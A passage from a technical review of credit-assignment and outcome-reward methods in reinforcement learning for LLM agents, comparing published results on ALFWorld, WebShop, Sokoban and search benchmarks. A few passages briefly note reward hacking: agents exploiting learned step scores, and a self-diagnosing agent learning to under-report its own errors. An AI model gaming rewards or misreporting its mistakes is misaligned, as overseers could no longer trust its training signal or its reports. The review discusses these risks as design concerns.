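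It is less clear why the starting model is better. Right after the supervised stage, it predicts the next board correctly 31.9% of the time. This accuracy rises to 44.4% by step 100 of RL and then levels off below 50%, while the success rate keeps climbing. The agent evidently keeps using its predictions, since they would not have become more accurate if it ignored them. But more than half of them are still wrong, and most of the later improvement in play comes from something other than more accurate predictions.

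### Transfer and other limits

Learning one game's rules did not help with another's. An agent trained with SPA on Sokoban scored 15.9 / 49.2 on FrozenLake, against 17.2 / 49.2 for the untrained model. This is discouraging for environment fitting, because SPA gave the agent a better grasp of its training environment but no measurable advantage elsewhere. The project page, *SPA*, also concludes that each environment still needs its own modelling.

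Transfer within a game went better. A model that had learned to predict a four-by-four FrozenLake grid then learned a six-by-six grid faster than models without prediction training, though not as well as one that had practised predictions on the larger grid. On Sokoban, Chen and colleagues moved an agent from a six-by-six board with one box to a ten-by-ten board with two. It scored higher than an agent trained directly on the harder boards (0.9 / 3.1 against 0.1 / 0.8), but both agents failed nearly every puzzle.

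Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from single runs of small models. Nearly all their Pass@8 scores are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 puzzles. For a score near 50%, the sampling error on such a set is about three percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. SPA's 40-point gains on FrozenLake far exceed that error, but the 1.7-point gain on Sokoban under GRPO and the smallest model's drop in Pass@8 on FrozenLake are well within it. Chen and colleagues also report that training is fragile in environments with random events, where even a perfect model could not always predict the next state.

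Another stated limit of SPA is that it needs the true state from the simulator, both for the coordinates and for the corrected predictions. A Sokoban program can print its exact board at any moment, but usually nobody has a complete description of the state behind a terminal or a website. World-model training in those settings has to use what the agent sees, as ECHO does.

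## The view that credit should be assigned step by step

Suppose a search agent has to find the year the founder of a small museum died. It finds the museum, then the founder's name, then the founder's biography, but answers with the year of birth. The attempt scores 0, and GRPO penalises the three useful turns as much as the mistake. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) base their argument for repairing the reward signal on attempts like this one.

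Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, give some idea of how poorly the final score reflects individual turns. They had a strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, list the errors in 2,880 attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks and quote the transcript for each one. After they discarded errors whose quotation did not match the transcript, failed attempts averaged 5.1 errors and successful ones 3.4. By that count, the two kinds of attempt differ much less in conduct than in score, which is 0 for failure and 1 for success.

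In the same team's early ALFWorld runs, all eight attempts had the same outcome in 59–64% of groups. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the very start of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop.

The transcript already records what happened at each turn, so this argument requires neither new training tasks nor the environment's true state, which SPA needs. The difficulty is converting that record into credit.

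### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) in 2025. It keeps GRPO's comparison between whole attempts and adds a comparison between single turns. After a group of attempts finishes, GiGPO finds turns where the agent received an identical observation, such as the same web page. It treats these turns as visits to one state and compares the results that followed each one.

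*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the step advantage and the combined advantage as

$$A^{S}_t = \frac{g_t - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathcal{G}}(g)}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathcal{G}}(g)}, \qquad A_t = A^{E} + \omega A^{S}_t$$

The episode advantage $A^E$ is the GRPO advantage, computed over all attempts at the task. The step advantage $A^S_t$ is computed only over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of turns that share an observation. The return $g_t$ is the reward that follows turn $t$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each turn of delay, and $\omega$ is a fixed weight.

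For example, an agent might try eight times to buy a lamp in an online shop. Four attempts reach the same product page. Two of these select the requested size (action A) and later succeed, and two buy the lamp immediately (action B) and fail. The other four fail without reaching the page. Without discounting, the returns at the product page are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The step advantage is therefore +1 for action A and −1 for action B. With two successes in eight attempts, the episode advantage is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. With $\omega = 1$, the two advantages add up to +2.73 for selecting the size and −1.58 for buying immediately, so both updates are strongest at the turn where the attempts diverged.

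Discounting also favors faster successes. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the two successes come 3 and 8 turns after the product page, the returns are 0.86, 0.66, 0 and 0. The step advantages become +1.24 for the faster success, +0.73 for the slower one and −0.98 for each failure.

If the shop shows every visitor a different list of recommended products, no two attempts include the same page, so each turn is the only one in its set $\mathcal{G}$. Its return then equals the set's mean, its step advantage is 0, and GiGPO becomes GRPO. The advantage goes back to +1.73 for selecting the size and −0.58 for buying too early, each matching every other turn in its attempt.

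GiGPO can also misassign credit when agents have the same observation but different histories. Two household agents may both be standing in front of a closed fridge, but only one is already carrying the potato that the task requires. If that agent succeeds, GiGPO credits its action at the fridge for something it did earlier. HGPO, a refinement of GiGPO, addresses this by also comparing the histories that led to the observation.

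GiGPO is a popular baseline because it needs no second model and no additional attempts. The three teams above compared it with GRPO, as did *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The table below shows the percentage of tasks solved. VisualSokoban is Sokoban with images, BrowseComp-Plus consists of hard questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents, and GAIA includes questions that require browsing the live web.

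| Experiment | Task | Model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | ALFWorld, new rooms | 1.5B | 63.7 | 86.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | WebShop | 1.5B | 59.1 | 66.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ALFWorld | 1.7B | 43.3 | 41.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ALFWorld | 4B | 49.3 | 73.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | WebShop | 7B | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | VisualSokoban | 7B | 85.6 | 85.9 |
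| Tao and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 4B | 30.0 | 27.7 |
| Tao and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 30B | 36.4 | 33.0 |
| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 8B | 27.7 | 26.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 32B | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | GAIA | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3 | 13.3 |

GiGPO's large gains are on ALFWorld, where agents move among a few rooms and objects and keep returning to the same observations. On the search tasks, it scores below GRPO in four of five comparisons. A lack of matching states can't explain its collapse on GAIA, because without matches GiGPO would equal GRPO. False matches are a more likely cause, since Yin and colleagues grouped turns whose observations had similar text. However, all these teams were promoting their own methods and may not have tuned GiGPO as carefully as its developers would.

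GiGPO gives the step advantage the same weight at every turn. Its successor GACA, from the *Granularity-Adaptive* paper, adjusts the weight according to how surprising the agent's response was. It averages the negative log-probability of the response's tokens and divides this by the average for the whole attempt. If the result is $c_t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{E} + \lambda_t A^{S}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

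The same-state comparison gets a weight of 0.75 when a response is of average surprise, and all the weight when it is twice as surprising. GACA's developers reason that a surprising response marks a point where the model could easily have acted differently, so comparing actions is most informative there. They tested this by sampling 32 new responses at each of 64 points. Two samples chose different actions 18% of the time at points with higher scores, compared with 10% at points with lower scores.

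With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA solves 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks, against published figures of 72.8% for GRPO and 86.7% for GiGPO. Those baselines come from Feng and colleagues' experiments, while GACA's figure comes from the best checkpoint of a 300-update run. GACA's ablations give a fairer comparison because they use the same setup. The episode advantage alone, which is nearly GRPO, already scores 85.9% there, so more than half of the 24-point lead over the published GRPO figure does not come from step-level credit. A fixed, equal mixture of the two advantages adds 7 points, and the adaptive weights add another 4. Shuffling the weights among the turns of each attempt lowers the score to 88.5%, below the fixed mixture, so it matters which turns get which weights. The adaptive step takes only 0.09 seconds of a 372-second iteration.

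### Estimating the value of each turn

If attempts rarely pass through the same state, a method can instead estimate how close each attempt is to success after every turn. PPO's critic does this, but it has to learn its estimates from the final scores. TRACE, a method by Tao and colleagues, avoids training a critic by using the correct answer, which is available during training. After each tool call, it gives the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the original model and measures how probable the correct answer has become.

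Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls. It is at most 0, and a value closer to 0 means that the answer is easier to predict. TRACE measures the remaining gap as $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$ and defines the value of the transcript and the credit for the next turn as

$$V_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

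Suppose the gap is 4.0 at the start of the museum question. A search returns some links but leaves the gap unchanged, so its credit is 0. Opening the founder's biography cuts the gap to 2.0, for a credit of log(4.0/2.0), or 0.69. Opening a page about someone else with the same name then raises the gap to 3.2, for a credit of −0.47. The credits add up to 0.22, which is log(4.0/3.2). This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't increase it by adding useless turns.

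The search deserves some credit too, since it produced the link to the biography. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This raises the search's credit to 0.10, but the total no longer depends only on the endpoints.

TRACE computes the final advantage by adding 0.2 times the turn credit to the GRPO advantage, plus an extra share of the outcome for the last few turns. At these settings, it mostly reduces the penalty on useful turns rather than removing it. In a group with two successes in eight, every turn of a failed attempt starts with an advantage of −0.58. A turn that halves the gap adds only about 0.14, even before the averaging. To bring its advantage to zero, a turn would have to shrink the gap by a factor of about 18.

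Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on synthetic search questions, using the same data, tools and final reward for every method. On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE reached 35.6% accuracy with the smaller model and 42.6% with the larger one, compared with 30.0% and 36.4% for GRPO. The best baseline with the larger model was GSPO, another outcome-only algorithm, which scored 39.7%, about 3 points below TRACE. TRACE also beat GRPO and GSPO on three benchmarks that use the live web, including one in Chinese. These results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

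TRACE needs an additional pass through the frozen model for each transcript, and its agents started making longer searches earlier in training than GRPO's. The two methods therefore used different amounts of computation for the same number of attempts. TRACE is also sensitive to its settings. When Tao and colleagues extended the look-ahead too far, accuracy dropped to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO's.

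TRACE assumes that progress makes the correct answer easier to predict, which is plausible when the answer is a name or a year. But a programming task may have thousands of acceptable solutions, each spread over several files, so the probability of any one solution is a poor measure of the agent's progress. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that coding agents would need a signal from running the code.

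### Training a second model to score the steps

A process reward model scores intermediate steps instead of only the final result. Developers usually train one on steps that people or other models have labelled, which is expensive. Liu and colleagues train theirs alongside the agent, using only information about which attempts succeeded. They call the method online process reward learning, or OPRL.

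The process reward model is a second language model, which normally starts as a copy of the agent. At each training step, OPRL pairs successful attempts $\tau^+$ with failed attempts $\tau^-$ and trains the second model to raise the probability of the successful attempt relative to the failed one. The loss comes from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers:

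$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the process reward model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before its update, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.05. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so a preference between whole attempts breaks up into a score for each action:

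$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

If the second model assigns an action twice the probability that the agent did, the action gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. OPRL standardises these rewards over all the steps in the group and adds the result to the episode advantage with equal weight. An action therefore gains credit if it resembles the actions in successful attempts, even when it occurs in a failed one.

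With a 7-billion-parameter model, OPRL solved 86.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 84.1% for GiGPO and 77.4% for RLOO, the outcome-only algorithm on which Liu and colleagues built it. The lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain was clearer on VisualSokoban, a game where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. OPRL scored 91.7% there, compared with 85.9% for GiGPO and 86.3% for RLOO. In an ablation on WebShop, scoring each token separately instead of whole turns lowered success from 89.1% to 82.0% (one run each).

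OPRL can also handle tasks without a definite right answer, because it needs only a ranking of attempts. In SOTOPIA, agents play out social situations and another language model rates from 0 to 10 how well they achieved their goals. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 14% and 48% on the hard scenarios, but these figures appear to be point gains multiplied by 100. The "48%" is a rise from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 7%, and the "14%" similarly corresponds to about 2%.

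OPRL needs no additional attempts, but it has to store and train a second large model, so baselines trained for the same number of steps used less computation. On WebShop it reached plain RLOO's score in about half as many steps, which could offset the extra computation per step. The assumption most likely to fail is that actions common in successful attempts contributed to the success. Successful shoppers might read more reviews only because easier products have more of them. The agent can also learn to exploit a learned score of this kind.

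### Having the agent diagnose its own errors

FAULT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, turns explanations of what went wrong in an attempt into numbers. It starts with error reports from GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than the agent. Each report contains a type of error, a turn and an exact quotation from that turn. Zhu and colleagues sort the errors into a fixed list of types and fine-tune the agent to write reports in the same format. During RL, the agent diagnoses each of its own attempts three times without GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing whether the attempt succeeded. A program ignores any reported error whose quotation does not appear in the turn it cites.

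The next problem is how much each error matters. FAULT compares attempts at the same task and estimates, by a form of logistic regression, how strongly each type of error goes with failure. It converts the results into prices between 0 and 1 and updates them as training proceeds. For an attempt with errors of type $k$ at a rate of $x_k$ per turn and prices $w_k$, the total penalty $P$ and the share $\delta_t$ that falls on turn $t$ are

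$$P = \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_k w_k x_k,\ 0,\ 1\Big), \qquad \delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

where $h_t$ is the summed price of the errors at turn $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. In a hypothetical 20-turn attempt, an agent searches the same empty drawer again on two occasions (price 0.4 each) and once heats the wrong object (price 1.0). The sum is 1.8/20, or 0.09. Heating the wrong object takes 56% of the penalty, each repeated search takes 22%, and the other 17 turns take none. FAULT subtracts these shares from the reward and then makes GiGPO's two comparisons. A cap keeps the penalty smaller than the difference between success and failure.

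An agent that diagnoses itself could learn to report nothing. FAULT removes the direct incentive to do so by not applying reward-based updates to the text of the diagnoses.

On 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 91.0% with FAULT, 49.3% with GRPO and 73.9% with GiGPO. However, FAULT's agent had already trained on the stronger model's diagnoses. When Zhu and colleagues ran both baselines from that same starting point, GRPO solved 71.6% and GiGPO 80.6%. Learning to write diagnoses therefore accounts for about half of FAULT's gain over GRPO, before any step-level penalty. FAULT's remaining gain over GiGPO is 10.4 points, or 14 tasks.

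The benefit is smaller on shorter tasks. On WebShop, where the limit is 15 turns rather than ALFWorld's 30, FAULT beats GiGPO by 5 points on task score from the same starting point, though only FAULT trained on that graded score. On search questions with a limit of four turns, FAULT trails GiGPO by 2.7 points. One would expect this pattern if step-level credit mainly helps when there are many steps to choose from.

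FAULT also requires 384 self-diagnoses for every update of 128 attempts, and each diagnosis involves reading a whole transcript. The baselines did no self-diagnosis. Shorter attempts offset some of this extra computation, since FAULT's training attempts on ALFWorld ended up averaging 12 turns, compared with about 22 for GRPO. The method also assumes that the agent can find its own mistakes. Before RL, the diagnoser placed the main error within two turns of the location given by GPT-5.6 Sol only 48% of the time, below the 60% standard set by Zhu and colleagues.

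### Citing decisive turns

Self-Credit (Yin et al., October 2026) assigns credit using summaries that the agent already needs. Long searches overflow a model's context, so once the transcript reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent replaces it with a summary. Self-Credit prompts the agent to end each summary by citing the few decisive turns.

An agent could cite everything, or cite the wrong turns, so Self-Credit checks the citations against the other attempts in the group. It treats two searches as the same action if they return largely the same documents. In a successful attempt, it normally multiplies a cited turn's advantage by 1.5. The factor rises to 2.5 if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and falls to 1 if failed attempts cite it too. In a failed attempt, it multiplies a turn's negative advantage by 1.5 if at least two failed attempts and no successful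 ones cite that turn, and this factor declines to 1 over training. Every other turn in a failed attempt keeps the full negative advantage, even if successful attempts relied on the same search, so Self-Credit does not resolve the original complaint about useful actions in failed attempts.

Self-Credit nevertheless has strong results. On BrowseComp-Plus, it reached 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 33.3% and 27.7% for GRPO. However, the two methods used very different amounts of compute. Every method trained on the same number of attempts, but at 32B Self-Credit's agents took about 39 turns per question and GRPO's took about 13, because GRPO's agents had no way to summarise and continue.

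SUPO is a better baseline because it uses summaries without step-level credit and took about 41 turns at 32B. It scored 36.9%, 10 points below Self-Credit at a similar length. The strongest baseline, which is also called ECHO but is unrelated to Shrivastava and colleagues' method, scored 41.4% with 46 turns. The test set has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead over this baseline is about five questions, though Yin and colleagues averaged three runs.

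The agent's own judgement was not enough. Boosting every cited turn in successful attempts, without the comparison between attempts, gave the 8B model a score of 28.9%, below SUPO's 32.1% with no step-level credit. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, the same model searched excessively and often failed to commit to an answer.

### Asking an outside model

On December 1, 2026, Fan and colleagues published a simpler method, DM-PRM. It sends the transcript to a "decision model", which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text, and asks for each step whether it made progress toward completing the task. They used Jev 1.13, a commercial model, without any further training. If $p_t$ is its answer for turn $t$, the new advantage is

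$$A_t = A^{\text{RL}}_t + w\,\frac{p_t - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

where $A^{\text{RL}}_t$ comes from GRPO or any similar algorithm, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers over all steps in the group, and $w$ is a weight. On ALFWorld $w$ is 1, so a useful step in a failed attempt can easily end up with a positive advantage. An answer one standard deviation above the mean turns −0.58 into +0.42.

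Comparing steps with the group mean caused a problem on WebShop. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so its purchases get low scores while its searches get high ones. Training with this formula would therefore have led the agent to keep browsing and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases, and by reducing $w$ to 0.3. The problem was visible before any update to anyone who inspected the first batch of attempts.

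With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding this credit to GRPO raised success from 63.7% to 92.9% in ALFWorld rooms not seen in training, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. GiGPO alone scored 86.6% and 66.1% on the same two benchmarks. The credit also improved GiGPO and GraphGPO, a method that links states into a graph, but by less. The best combination, with GraphGPO, solved 75.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 73.8% for GraphGPO alone.

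Of the autumn results, this one has the fairest comparison of compute. Fan and colleagues trained every method for 150 iterations of 128 attempts and repeated the main comparison on ALFWorld three times. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run. Because the agents finished their tasks sooner, an ALFWorld run used over a third fewer environment steps than a GRPO run and took less time overall.

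But DM-PRM had more information than its baselines. GRPO and GiGPO learned only from the final scores, while DM-PRM also drew on a closed model whose training data Fan and colleagues don't know. The ALFWorld question even specified which moves should count as progress and which should not. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge that the small agent acquired from a more capable model and the people who wrote its prompts. Experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent can't show whether an agent as capable as its judge would benefit.

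### When every attempt fails

A method that only redistributes the outcome reward gives no learning signal when all outcomes are 0. GiGPO's returns are then all 0, so both of its comparisons give 0, and GACA combines two values that are both 0. Self-Credit multiplies an advantage of 0 by its weights. Some training software also penalises invalid commands, which gives these methods a small signal about format but none about the task. The methods that continue to learn all use information other than the outcome reward.

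| Method | Learns when every attempt fails? | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GiGPO, GACA, Self-Credit | No | – |
| TRACE | Yes | The correct answer |
| OPRL | Yes | A second model trained on successes and failures at other tasks |
| FAULT | Yes | Self-diagnosis, learned initially from GPT-5.6 Sol |
| DM-PRM | Yes | An outside model |

OPRL is the weakest of these at the start of training. When every attempt in a group fails, it can't pair a better attempt with a worse one, so its second model isn't useful until the agent succeeds at something.

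Zhu and colleagues measured the difference on ALFWorld by counting groups whose credit varied enough to be useful, with all methods starting from the same model. GRPO could use 41% of groups, GiGPO 72% and FAULT 95%. In all of GiGPO's additional groups, every attempt succeeded, but discounting still favoured the faster ones. FAULT could use every group in which all attempts failed. Because it compares each turn with the group average, turns without a diagnosed error get a positive advantage in these groups. This encourages useful actions in failed attempts, but it equally encourages any mistake the diagnosis missed.

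## The view that outcome rewards work if the training tasks are broad enough

Most experiments behind the other two views trained a small model in one environment at a time. A defender of outcome rewards can reply that such training makes overfitting likely whatever the reward. Crediting individual turns in the practice shop that always lists the cheapest item first would only teach the agent to click the top result sooner. The ordinary outcome reward would discourage that habit if the agent trained across many shops that were arranged differently.

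There is a similar reply about credit assignment. In its basic form, RL changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the outcome reward of trajectory $\tau$ and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Every action in a trajectory gets the same weight, yet the average over all possible trajectories is exactly the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

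For example, opening the failing test first might raise a terminal agent's chance of success from 20% to 30%. If the agent does this in 100 of 200 attempts, the overall success rate is 25%. Measured against that average, each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Opening the test first receives 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25, or +5 in total, and the alternatives receive 20 × 0.75 − 80 × 0.25, or −5. The update therefore makes the better opening more likely, even though 70 failed attempts counted against it. On this view, crude credit assignment adds noise that more attempts reduce, but it adds no systematic error, at least before the clipping and normalisation used in practical algorithms.

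Outcome rewards do not always narrow what an agent can do. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO all beat their base models on Pass@k.

### What developers of open-weight models report

Supporters also argue that an outcome reward measures what the developer wants, while a score for an intermediate step is only an estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reached a similar conclusion while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when it tried process reward models, which score intermediate steps, and gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which quotes DeepSeek's January 2025 report on the model, the researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a model-based process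 reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline. DeepSeek instead trained an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with fixed rules that checked its answers and their format.

The first objection is weaker for agents than for reasoning models, because an agent's action clearly ends when the environment responds. The other two still apply. Judging whether reading a particular file was useful can be just as hard as judging a line of a proof.

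Outcome rewards have since worked on much longer tasks. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen developers trained agents on real software repositories, in attempts of up to 200 turns, with a reward that depended only on whether an evaluation script passed. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of software issues in several programming languages. The developers had first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, which reduces the number of silent groups.

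Xiaomi trained two models on a larger scale for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The loss gives each trajectory a single advantage, as GRPO does. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 trajectories. The tasks covered coding, general workflows, visual work and cybersecurity, and the agents worked in several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. During RL, the larger model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. RL cost $2.6 million for the larger model, which has about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller one.

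Xiaomi's reward, however, also depended on a grader that compared the attempts in each group, so two solutions that both passed the tests could receive different credit. This grading took 12.7% of the RL budget for the larger model. It distinguishes better attempts from worse ones but does not identify the turn at which an attempt went wrong.

The training of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) supports the view only in part. DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in different domains. Tests or fixed rules scored the tasks that were easy to verify, and the model itself judged the others against written criteria. To combine the specialists, DeepSeek replaced its earlier mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the final model generates its own attempts and more than ten specialists supply target probabilities for every token. DeepSeek says this avoids the performance loss that often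 comes with mixed RL. Outcome rewards thus helped produce the specialists, but the released model learned to combine their skills from a much denser signal.

Other developers keep the outcome reward and add something to it:

- Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has an orchestrator that divides work among sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), it received bonuses for useful parallel work and for sub-agents that finished. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so that only the task outcome counted at the end.
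- *Agent World Model* (2026) adds a check on the format of every tool call. A malformed call ends the attempt with a reward of −1, because its developers considered outcome rewards alone possibly "insufficient and inefficient" for agents.
- In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a judge scores only the finished research report, but the developers chose PPO because its critic provides a signal for each token.

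*Orchard* (2026) compares outcome rewards with denser ones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The starting model solved 61.4% of the issues. Training with a process reward raised this to 69.7%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 69.3%, which matched the developers' method based on checking outcomes. The process reward therefore beat the outcome-based method by only about half a point.

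These results show that outcome rewards can train strong agents on long tasks, but not that breadth is the reason. Xiaomi, for instance, increased the batch size, the variety of environments and the amount of grading at the same time. Moonshot says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that RL across general, agentic and coding domains enabled "compositional generalization", the ability to combine skills in new ways. Testing such a claim requires training runs that differ only in breadth.

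### New environments compared with more attempts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a comparison with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, each over a 32-fold range. When they varied environments or tasks, they held the number of updates and attempts constant. They defined the loss as $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

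$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the quantity they varied and $L_\infty$ is the loss that more of it cannot remove. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that the rest of the loss shrinks faster. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding tasks, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling each quantity therefore removes about 25%, 16% and 7% of the loss that it can affect. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no gain.

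The exponent also depends on what is new about the environment. In domains where the types of change could be distinguished, it was 0.44 for new repositories, apps or websites, 0.28 for changes to the tools or rules within an existing one, and only 0.07 for new content alone, such as another issue in the same repository.

The study also bears on step-level credit. Rewards with at least three checkable intermediate signals per attempt had the same effect as 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, but they did not change the exponents for environments or tasks. Denser rewards therefore reduced the number of attempts needed but did not replace variety in environments and tasks. This is the best evidence for the breadth view, although it doesn't cover methods such as GiGPO, which derive step credit from outcomes.

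The exponents describe how quickly returns diminish, not the total size of each benefit, and He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents. The tests also stayed close to the training domain. For example, a software agent was tested on new repositories, and a web agent only on new tasks. The results don't show whether an agent trained on many repositories would do better at shopping tasks.

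### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between different kinds of environment. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

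| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

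The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 in the others. The 3-billion-parameter model gained on average about 51 points where it trained and 3.3 elsewhere. Most of what the agents learned was therefore specific to one environment, but it did carry over to other tasks within that environment. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

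Some skills transferred to unseen environments. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18 points. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. However, the score fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment.

The largest fall was on WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list, which the other environments don't provide. But the list alone can't explain the fall, because the 3-billion-parameter model trained on BabyAI with the same list and improved on WebShop from 15.30 to 28.36.

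Training in a second environment did not reliably solve the problem. An agent trained on TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 on WebShop, compared with 38.30 after TextCraft alone. All three agents that trained on TextCraft and then on an environment other than ALFWorld got worse at ALFWorld. Order also mattered, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order did.

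Agents trained in all five environments performed well in each, whether they trained on them in sequence or mixed together. This is encouraging for a developer who can train on every environment the agent will meet, but it doesn't show whether the training transfers to unfamiliar environments, because none of the five was held out for testing.

### Which environments do the least harm elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which properties of a training environment help an agent keep its abilities in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two starting checkpoints, one with 20 steps of RL on WebShop and the other with SFT on expert demonstrations from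 SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

From the second checkpoint, RL lowered success in every unseen environment. The table shows the changes in percentage points and their average across the three unseen environments.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Average length of attempt (turns) | Change there | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
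| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to state richness and planning complexity. State richness is the amount of information the agent must process at each turn. They estimate planning complexity from the average length of an attempt, counting each failure as 50 turns. SciWorld and Sokoban are relatively high on both. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm than training on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

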